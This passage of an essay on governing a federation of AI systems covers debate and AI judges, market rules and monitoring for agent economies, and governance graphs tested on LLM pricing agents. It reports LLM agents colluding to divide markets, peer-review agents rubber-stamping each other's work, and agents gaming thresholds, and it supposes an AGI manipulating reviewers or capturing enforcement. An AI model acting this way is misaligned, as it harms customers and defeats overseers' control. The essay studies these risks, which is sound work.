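| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
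| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In both studies, people judged better after a debate but no better after hearing one adviser. Rahman and colleagues found that when a lone adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still gave the right answer afterwards. This is a good reason for ministers to have at least two AI advisers. However, the people judging unfamiliar science were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, which would be alarming in people choosing a vaccine.

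Voting did better than individual judgement, at least when the researchers combined people's separate answers afterwards. Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A cabinet might do better to hear the AI advisers argue and then vote without much discussion.

The evidence on AI judges is mixed, which is a problem for any federation where AI systems do most of the auditing. Debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but made the small Gemma model much less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges.

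AI judges on panels tended to conform. Carro and colleagues planted true beliefs in some judges and false ones in others, then let them discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

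Some of the improvement credited to discussion among AI models may also come from asking several times. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reports that simple majority voting accounts for most of the gains attributed to discussion. For one small Qwen model, voting alone raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) finds that debate beats voting only slightly on average when both use the same amount of computation, with many gains and losses that cancel out.

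A more promising result comes from an arrangement close to Drexler's, in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a weaker model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single criticism produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

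In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on a critic. A health ministry could run these tests on old vaccination plans whose results it already knows. It would learn less about how its systems would handle a new virus or a plan unlike any tried before.

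## How would common rules and penalties govern a population of AI systems?

An auditor will struggle to understand the plans of an AI system more capable than itself. Some researchers therefore want to regulate what AI systems do to each other, such as the payments they make and the messages they send, because anyone with access to the records can check these. Financial regulators already work this way. They can demand a deposit, record every trade and halt the market when prices collapse, all without knowing what traders are thinking. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* describes how an economy of AI agents could run on such rules, and *Institutional AI* puts the penalties into a precise format and tests them.

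### A general intelligence that nobody built

In Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence emerges from a network of narrower agents. They give the example of a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. A network that could complete nearly any intellectual task this way would be an AGI, even though no company had trained one.

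The reasons to expect a patchwork AGI are mainly economic. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough and use specialised agents for what those models can't do. Common technical standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, let agents pass tasks to one another. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will come later, if at all. If it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

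A patchwork AGI might arrive unnoticed, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone. Such a group could include people too, if the agents set the goals and hired people for narrow jobs.

The hypothesis looks less likely if one model can soon do everything. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. But METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues that teams of specialised agents should still beat one large model, partly because of a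 theorem that no learning method is best at every possible task. However, the theorem also covers random tasks that nobody would set, so it is weak evidence about the tasks people care about.

The proposed rules could be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to apply equally to several complete AGIs that interact, as the members of an AGI federation would.

### Four layers of protection

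The DeepMind framework has four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the terms on which agents deal with each other | Verified identities, deposits, charges, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for joining the market | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, alignment of each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch problems that the rules did not foresee | Human inspectors, simulated attacks, tools that trace the cause of a failure |
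| Regulation | Back the market with law | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

Tomašev and colleagues expect each layer to fail sometimes, but they rely on the layers failing for mostly unrelated reasons, so that one catches what another misses. That assumption is doubtful if similar language models act as the traders, the judges and the monitors, since today's models make many of the same mistakes. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software fails for different reasons than a language model does, so it probably adds more protection than another AI reviewer would.

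The agents would trade inside a "sandbox", an environment with controlled connections to the internet, the banking system and the power grid. People would approve important actions before they took effect outside. The agents are only useful if their work affects the outside world, but every connection that allows this could also let them do harm. People also couldn't review millions of actions a day, and a very capable system might learn to manipulate the reviewers.

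### One transaction from start to finish

Suppose a city's water utility uses an AI agent to hire another agent to schedule pipe repairs. Any agent that bids for the job must identify itself with a cryptographic key that nobody can forge. A central directory lists the key alongside the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. If the agent creates helpers, the directory lists the same owner for them, so the owner can't avoid blame by having a helper do the work.

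Because a burst pipe could flood homes, the agent must also place a deposit of, say, $20,000 in an account that neither side controls. A smart contract holds the payment and sets the terms of the job, which might include a limit on computing power and a ban on reading customers' bank details.

While the agent works, it pays for the harm it does to others. For example, if it fills a shared database of pipe records with near-copies of existing records, searches become slower and less accurate for every agent that uses the database. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee that rises with the similarity of a new entry to existing ones. An entry that is 95% redundant would be expensive to add, and a new, verifiable record would be cheap. Economists call a charge like this a Pigouvian tax. It would need adjusting for each use, since duplicates are sometimes worth having.

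Now suppose a fault makes the agent create hundreds of helpers, which overwhelm suppliers with requests. A circuit breaker, similar to the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use, would first slow the agent down or raise its fees. If the surge spread, the circuit breaker would pause all but essential activity across the market until someone had found the cause. Someone would have to decide in advance what counts as essential, because pausing urgent pipe repairs, for example, could cause a flood.

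When the schedule is ready, an AI judge compares it with the contract. The judge has to be an AI because ordinary software can check whether the agent met a deadline, but not whether the schedule makes sense. If the judge approves, the agent receives its $10,000 and gets its deposit back. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the deposit goes to the utility or to an insurance pool.

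The size of the deposit needed depends on how often the overseer catches violations. Suppose an agent could save $2,000 by skipping its safety checks, and the overseer would catch this 10% of the time. With a $20,000 deposit, the agent's expected loss is also $2,000, just enough to cancel the gain. If the overseer caught only 5% of violations, the deposit would have to be $40,000. Small firms might be unable to set aside that much, which would favour large companies. Careful agents would also lose money if the overseer wrongly condemned them. If this happened on 1% of their jobs, a $20,000 deposit would cost them an average of $200 per job.

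A deposit also caps what the agent can lose. If a burst pipe did $5 million of damage, a $20,000 deposit would cover very little of it. The utility would need insurance or a lawsuit to recover the rest, and it could sue only if it knew who owned the agent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for price-fixing, between a fine that stays the same however much customers overpay and damages that grow with the harm.

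Careful agents could still lose business to careless ones. An agent that spends $2,000 on safety checks has to charge more than one that skips them. If buyers can't tell the difference, they will hire the cheaper agent, and the careful ones will leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection, and Tomašev and colleagues consider it a critical risk. They propose a safety certificate that would let careful agents charge more, though they admit that the risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance.

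A certificate like this would work best when the agent's mistakes hurt the buyer. The water utility doesn't want burst pipes, so it has a reason to pay for a careful agent. A company that wants to flood a rival's customers with misleading advertisements might prefer a careless one, so the law would probably have to require the certificate in such cases.

### A public ladder of penalties

The central idea of *Institutional AI* is a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. For example, an agent might be active, warned, fined or suspended. An active agent that appears to fix prices receives a warning. It returns to active standing after a set period of good behavior, but pays a fine if it offends again. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another called the Controller imposes the penalties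 the graph allows.

More formally, the graph is *G* = (*Q*, *E*, *δ*), where *Q* is the set of standings, *E* is the set of permitted moves, and *δ* gives an agent's next standing from its current one and its observed behaviour. Each move has a trigger, a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again. *Institutional AI* gives three examples of increasing complexity:

- **Two standings**, active and suspended, with about three settings to choose. This is easy to understand, but a small pricing anomaly could bring the same suspension as systematic market manipulation.
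- **Three standings**, with a warning in between and about nine settings. First offenders get a chance to stop.
- **Four standings**, with fines as well and at least eighteen settings. Penalties can match the offence more closely, but the graph is harder to understand and to calibrate.

The penalties distinguish the graph from a written code of conduct. *Institutional AI* takes this distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. "Firms must not divide the market" is a norm, and it becomes a rule when someone adds "or else they lose 35% of their profits". Since AI systems may not feel shame or care about their reputation as people do, the graph depends entirely on formal penalties.

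If an agent would get a payoff *u*(*a*) from an action *a*, the institution imposes a penalty *S*(*a*) that changes the payoff to *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). As long as the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking it, no agent benefits from breaking it alone. This assumes that the Oracle catches every violation and that agents don't break rules together, since a group might gain more than any of its members could separately.

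*Institutional AI* also claims that graphs make large populations easier to govern. Checking directly whether 100 agents will behave well together would mean examining each agent and all 4,950 pairs. A graph needs checking only once, and each new agent then adds only the work of monitoring that agent. This seems too optimistic, because whether a penalty is large enough depends on what agents can gain, and new agents can bring new opportunities. The Oracle also has to compare agents with each other to detect collusion, so its work could grow faster than the number of agents.

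The two proposals disagree about secrecy. *Institutional AI* would publish the whole graph, so that agents know what to expect and outsiders can check that the Controller is fair. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers, because an advanced agent would learn to stay just below any threshold it knew, for example by sending 999 requests a minute if 1,000 caused a halt. A federation could compromise, as tax authorities do when they publish the law and the penalties but not whom they will audit. But any secret trigger requires people to trust whoever sets it, which would be dangerous if someone captured the enforcement layer.

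*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents, and proposes testing them as hypotheses. The governance graph is one of the few that researchers have tested.

### The test in simulated markets

The test appears in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, and builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024). Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how many units of each product to make, up to 100 in total. This is a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2 dollars, where *Q* was the number of units of it the two firms made together. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for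 each firm. Each firm had instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices and market shares and keep notes.

If each firm chooses the output that maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800 a round. Customers pay for each firm's gain of about $356 through the higher price.

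The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, each prompt included a notice prohibiting collusion and market division. In the third, a governance graph added warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that returned to more competitive behaviour for two rounds could earn a credit that reduced its penalty.

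According to *Institutional AI*, a penalty deters collusion when *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability of the penalty, *S* is its size and Δ*π* is the gain from collusion. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630. Since the gain is $356, that fine alone should deter a firm that puts its chance of being fined above about 56%.

To measure collusion, the researchers looked at how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised in one product. They compared both figures with the competitive outcome and sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In three of the six configurations, both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used models from different companies. For each condition, the researchers ran each configuration 15 times, for a total of 90 runs.

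| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier, mixed pairs | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

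The governance graph reduced the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce it. The prohibition seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini firms had a higher mean tier with it than with no rules. Pairing models from different companies made little difference, so a federation probably couldn't prevent collusion just by choosing members from different developers.

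The graph's success involved frequent punishment. Across the 90 runs, the firms received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement at all. Every run still showed at least mild signs of collusion. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in penalties and still had no clean rounds to its credit. Repeated fines may be an acceptable way to control prices, because each round does limited damage and the firm can change its behavior in the next.

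### What a two-firm market can show about AGI

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that enforcement can change how AI agents behave when an instruction doesn't. However, the researchers measured the result using concentration and specialisation, which were also what the Oracle looked for, what the Controller fined firms for, and what notices in every round told firms to avoid by diversifying. The change may not extend to behaviour that the rules didn't target. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the repeated advice.

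Specialisation doesn't always hurt customers. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price would be $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33, and each firm would earn slightly less than it would by competing. Yet specialisation alone would put such a run in the severe tier. Some of the "severe collusion" may therefore have been overproduction by specialised firms rather than a successful cartel.

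*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how firms would react to each other, so high prices alone can't prove it. In a real cartel, if one firm undercuts the agreed price, the other cuts its prices too, which makes undercutting unprofitable. A better test of the governance graph would force one firm to undercut the agreed price and check whether its rival retaliated.

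Other experiments have given different results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested an AI "Warden" that fined firms in a market where they set prices instead of quantities. The Warden generally had little effect. Its fines were usually a few percent of profits, far below the 35% minimum rate in the governance graph, which may explain much of the difference.

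Written rules can work better than they did in the Cournot market. Across the 5,280 simulated episodes in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), a written constitution and a software guard that tracked where things came from each prevented every violation. A guard without that tracking let through 22 failures that the tracking guard stopped. A federation would still be unwise to rely on written rules alone.

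Penalties may come too late if agents have already learned to break a rule. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code. A rule required each agent to see the other's complete log before approving its work, but the agents could not follow it because the logs were thousands of characters long and they could send only short messages. Correct verdicts earned 10 points, so many pairs began approving each other's work from summaries. Cahyono then deducted 10 points for each such approval.

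| Model | Both agents approved, no penalty | With the penalty | With the penalty and an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty alone had no significant effect, but it was no larger than the reward for a correct verdict, so a larger one might have worked. An audit message naming the violation produced a clear improvement in only one model. Letting the agents send complete logs worked for all three models, and the agents then approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. A federation should check that its members are able to follow a rule before it punishes them for breaking it.

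*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which placed AI agents in government roles under three systems of authority, suggests that failures may depend less on the model than on the institution around it. The difference between models also complicates this finding. With the same penalty and audit message, GPT-6-Luna agents still broke the rule together in 19% of episodes and Gemini agents in 86%. An institution that worked with one generation of AI systems would need retesting with the next.

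*Institutional AI* acknowledges several limits of its market test. The test had only two firms, which could not sign contracts or hold private information, and no new competitors could enter. Fixed thresholds also encourage firms to look for loopholes. For example, a warning carried no fine and expired after a while, so a firm could collude until it received one, behave until it expired, and then collude again without paying a fine. The paper proposes deliberately searching for such loopholes and testing three or more firms that can communicate.

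An AGI would have far more ways to avoid a penalty than these firms did. Everything a firm could do in the market was a number visible to the Oracle, whereas an AGI might persuade an official in private or hide a fault in software that nobody would inspect for years. The condition *pS* ≥ Δ*π* would also be hard to meet if the gain were enormous. An AGI that expected to take over the enforcement layer would have little reason to fear a fine, because nobody could collect it afterwards.

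Penalties work best against harms that are visible, repeated and repairable, such as overcharging. A federation would have to prevent the first attempt at something like releasing a dangerous virus, for example by denying most systems access to laboratories. Tomašev and colleagues include such access controls in their market design, along with a rule that only certified agents can request high-stakes actions.

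## Does having several systems make human values easier to specify?

Penalties can only enforce written rules, and the people who write rules forget things. Critics object that a federation multiplies the problem of specifying values, because ten AGIs might need ten statements of what to pursue, plus an account of how they fit together, while a single AGI needs only one. Supporters reply that no single statement has to be right if the others make up for its mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim to escape the problem, since they want developers to safeguard each agent as well as the market it trades in.

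Whether having several systems makes human values easier to specify depends largely on how each system gets its values. They could all have the same specification, each could have a narrow value suited to its role, or each could act for one constituency. A dispute over groundwater shows how these options differ.

Suppose several AI systems manage the groundwater under a dry valley. There are 6 billion cubic metres of usable water, and rain adds 100 million a year. Farmers and a city want to pump a combined 250 million a year, which would use up the water in 40 years. A fishing town depends on a river that the groundwater feeds. Nobody has told any of the systems to consider the valley's future residents. This was an oversight, because most current residents, if asked, would say that their grandchildren should have water too.

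### The difficulty of writing even one

OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, is about 28,000 words long, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). The institute found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's first constitution for its models had fewer than 350 words, but the current one is about as long as the Model Spec. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority, with higher rules overriding lower ones, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is meant to give the model enough good values and wisdom to act well in situations no rule covers.

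Long rulebooks can contradict themselves. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to search for pairs that no response could satisfy together. The search flagged 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. For example, one rule requires the model to leave unchanged any part of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires that code should normally run. If a user wants comments added to a program that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back, the model has to break one of these rules.

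The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs. If five federation members each had a different rulebook of that length, there would be another 1.6 million pairs of rules from different members' books. Checking for conflicts still seems manageable, since nearly all of these pairs would concern unrelated matters and the search cost only $11.12 per confirmed contradiction. But such a check would not reveal the oversight in the valley, because a document that never mentions future residents can't contradict itself about them.

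Models also don't always follow their specifications. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, failed 70.7% of the hard constraints they tested from the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of the ones they tested from Anthropic's constitution. The documents aren't equally demanding, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. A Claude model also did the grading, although graders from two other companies ranked the tested models in the same order. A federation would have to check each member's behavior as well as its specification.

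### The same specification for every member

A single shared document takes the least work to write, and citizens can read and debate it. It also lets the systems check each other's work against a common standard. In the valley, the document might require every system to meet residents' needs, divide water fairly and compensate anyone who loses out. One system proposes pumping 250 million cubic metres a year and paying the fishing town for its lost catch. The others compare this with the document and find nothing wrong, and ten more reviewers with the same instructions would probably approve it too.

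Disagreement between members can still reveal some faults in a shared document. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, an employee about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models, including five from OpenAI, and had three AI judges check samples of the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. The judges faulted all five models in 9.7% of cases where the five disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% where they mostly agreed.

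If members with the same rulebook disagree, people should look for a contradiction or a vague phrase in it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rulebook is sound. If cases of agreement outnumbered cases of strong disagreement by more than about fourteen to one, most of the shared failures would occur without any disagreement to warn of them. Xie and colleagues point out that when all models resolve a contradiction the same way, the contradiction produces no disagreement. An omission is even harder to find, because if the rulebook doesn't mention future residents, members who overlook them aren't breaking any rule.

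Members might also interpret the same text differently. Pairs of judges in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, an OpenAI model had provided a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as a parent had asked. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but another rated it inaccurate because it left out well-established science. One of the valley's systems might similarly interpret dividing water "fairly" to include people not yet born, which would help, but only by luck.

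Whoever writes a shared specification chooses the values of every system that uses it. Lawfare, a legal publication, observes that today's AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, did not come from a democratic process. This matters more when all the systems share one specification, because there is no second one to compare it with.

### A narrow value for each role

Each of the valley's systems could have a value suited to its role, like the public auditors that Evans and colleagues propose. One might be responsible for a reliable water supply, one for fairness and one for cost. Each specification would be short and fairly easy to test, for example by counting the days when taps run dry. If people noticed that no system protected future residents, they could add one without rewriting the others.

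A system might pursue its measure far beyond what anyone wanted. The cost system might reject a pipeline from a distant lake because groundwater is cheaper, even if the groundwater would eventually run out. The fairness system might give every household the same number of litres, so a family caring for a dialysis patient at home would get no more than the owner of an empty holiday cottage. If a system for future residents counted only the water left in the ground, it would oppose pumping even for hospitals. Having several systems is meant to let the others resist such decisions. But unless the federation had a good aggregation rule, their compromise might reflect how well each system argues rather than how much residents care about each value.

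A limit is usually safer than a quantity to maximise. The system for future residents could enforce a rule that the groundwater may fall by no more than 1% (60 million cubic metres) a decade. This would allow about 106 million cubic metres of pumping a year, and the system would have no reason to save more. But somebody would still have to choose the 1%, and farmers would object strongly to a limit that cut the planned pumping by more than half.

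Today's models can follow an assigned value fairly well. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday dilemmas, with each answer expressing a different value, such as security or tradition. Four models told to pick the answer that best fitted a particular value did so correctly 88.7% of the time. Telling them to act as a person who held that value made them slightly less accurate, by up to 6.6% for one Gemini model.

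A model's other values can also affect how it performs its role. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models showed a small bias towards their own company across several tasks, although newer models were generally less biased. A system that audits a rival of its developer might therefore need to be audited itself. Values about society as a whole may be especially fragile. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models tended to give these values less priority in concrete conflicts than in abstract questions, and to give personal values more. This suggests that a system might endorse the interests of future generations in general but put a farmer whose orchard is dying first in a specific case, although the experiment wasn't about future generations.

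### One constituency for each member

If each member acts for one group of people, nobody has to define what is good for everyone. Farmers, for example, can tell their system what they want and correct it when it gets this wrong. *Living constitutions* proposes a similar arrangement in which countries develop constitutions for their national AI models with public participation. One practical reason to separate the groups comes from an earlier project that asked 1,002 people to help write an AI constitution. According to Zhang and colleagues, different groups in that project prioritized conflicting values.

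In the valley, the fishing town's system would object to the pumping plan because the river would dry up. Its objection would also protect future residents, although nobody had asked it to protect them. But that protection would fail if the farmers offered the town enough money to accept the plan. Every constituency would then be satisfied, and the water would still run out in 40 years. People could appoint a system to act for future residents, but its constituents could never instruct it or complain that it had misrepresented them.

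Living constituents can complain, which gives their system a reason to keep them happy whether or not that serves them. The city's system could please residents by telling them that forecasts of a shortage are exaggerated and that their lawns do no harm. It could also shape what they want. If it spent ten years persuading them that the valley should be a place for one generation to get rich and leave, a survey would show that it represented them perfectly. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites research on AI assistants suggesting that systems aligned with a user's values may foster dependency and distort judgement. This evidence is indirect, because those assistants did not represent anyone politically.

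Members of a constituency may also disagree with one another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared people's verdicts on moral dilemmas with those of language models. The models' verdicts matched people's well when people mostly agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of verdicts on each side differed from people's by about 34 percentage points for GPT-based models, and still by about 30 for a council of models. The models often gave only one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. If small farmers wanted to save water and large ones didn't, the farmers' system might present one side's view as everyone's.

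Loyalty to a constituency can also conflict with duties to everyone else. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) studies agents in regulated industries that discover wrongdoing. The company may want the agent to follow instructions, while a regulator may want it to report the wrongdoing. If the farmers' system found an illegal well, it would face the same choice. Its specification would have to define when the public comes first, so even a system with a single constituency needs some values its constituents did not choose.

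### When rough specifications correct one another

Supporters can accept all these failures and still argue that several rough specifications are safer than one. Suppose that *w* is the weight people would want an interest to have after careful thought, and that member *i* gives it a weight of *w* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is an error all members share and *e*ᵢ is specific to member *i*. If the specific errors are independent, with mean zero and typical size *σ*, averaging the weights from *n* members reduces their typical effect to *σ*/√*n*. Nine members would cut it to a third. But adding members does not reduce *b*, and in the valley *b* removes the whole weight of future residents.

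Averaging also works badly when only one member has noticed something. Suppose future residents should have 30% of the weight in a decision, but only one of five members gives them 30% and the others give them none, so the average is 6%. A rule that let any member force a public review would work better, because residents would learn of the omission and could decide how much it matters. This rule would also cause more false alarms, as happens when any one of several reviewers can block a plan.

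Rough specifications can therefore correct an omission if at least one member gives weight to what the others missed, has the power to make people consider it, and does so before the damage is permanent. People also have to recognise the omission as a mistake. They would do so if future residents were left out, because most people in the valley already want water for their grandchildren. But if farmers want to pump more and the fishing town wants them to pump less, neither side has made an error that the other could correct. The federation could find a compromise, but one halfway between their wishes is not necessarily closer to what is right.

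The published documents offer a small example of this kind of correction. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, praises Anthropic for discussing at length the danger that people could use AI to take power. He asks what an OpenAI model should do in such situations, and what harm it would do to add to OpenAI's Model Spec that the company wants to avoid concentrations of power, including its own. He also criticises Anthropic's approach, because he thinks AI systems need laws as people do. Different authors had noticed different problems, and comparing their work exposed a possible gap in the Model Spec. But a person made this comparison, and OpenAI still had to decide whether to change the document.

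### How much models' values differ

Models from different companies appear to have different priorities. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, at least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these totals don't measure how often models would disagree in ordinary use.

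Models also differ in how they respond when they notice a conflict between values. On one set of such conflicts in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully every time, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% of cases and asked a clarifying question in 60%. A member that asks questions could be valuable in a federation, since asking "Whose needs should I count?" might be enough to prompt someone to mention future residents.

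The most useful comparison with people comes from medicine. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of twelve models and 25 American doctors in 50 difficult cases. In one, they had to choose between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will and letting them go. The study used these choices to estimate how much weight each model and doctor gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. The average difference between two models' priorities was 0.100 on a standard measure, compared with 0.114 between two doctors'. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the study gives no sign that models' values are more uniform than doctors'.

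However, models from OpenAI, xAI, Moonshot AI and Perplexity appeared to make the same mistake. They gave patients' wishes between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, while the doctors together gave them 43.7%. A panel of those four models would look diverse but would probably override patients too readily. The estimates depend on how the researchers labelled each choice, and when other doctors relabelled the choices, the ranking of values changed for most models. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether combining several models would produce better recommendations.

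Huang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about diversity. They counted how often each of ten American and Chinese models chose each of ten values. The counts for every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

This result may exaggerate the difference. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so their totals contain much more random variation than the models' totals, most of which come from 75,000 answers each. The average across all the people also correlated with the models at 0.99, perhaps because the answers that expressed some values were better advice. Matching totals can also hide disagreement about particular cases. For example, two models could each side with the city in 50 of 100 water disputes, but never in the same dispute.

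Greater capability may not make models' values more human, either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weigh moral concerns differently, but that larger and more capable models from every major company were further from its human baseline. The study describes its findings as preliminary. If the pattern is real and the models are moving away from the baseline in the same direction, future systems could differ from each other and still share an error that grows with capability.

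People setting up a federation could test for shared omissions before they choose its members. They could give each candidate the valley's water dispute, without mentioning future residents, and see which ones bring them up. If none did, adding more of these candidates would not help, and people would have to write that concern into at least one specification themselves. They could repeat the test for other easily forgotten interests, but only those they had already thought of.

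## How would the systems combine conflicting human interests?

Even if every member of an AGI federation knew exactly what its constituency wanted, the members would need an aggregation rule to reach one decision when constituencies disagree. Mathematicians and economists have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, in a field now known as social choice theory, and some of their results hold however intelligent the voters are.

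### A majority vote that goes in circles

Suppose the systems for the dry valley's farmers, city and fishing town have to choose between a reservoir, a pipeline from a distant lake, and a strict limit on pumping. They rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Reservoir | Pipeline | Limit |
| City | Pipeline | Limit | Reservoir |
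| Fishing town | Limit | Reservoir | Pipeline |

The reservoir beats the pipeline by two votes to one, the pipeline beats the limit, and the limit beats the reservoir. Whatever the members choose, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. If the members vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

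If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle would be about 6% (12 of the 216 combinations). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that this chance grows with more voters and more options, but that cycles can be much rarer when preferences are even slightly less random.

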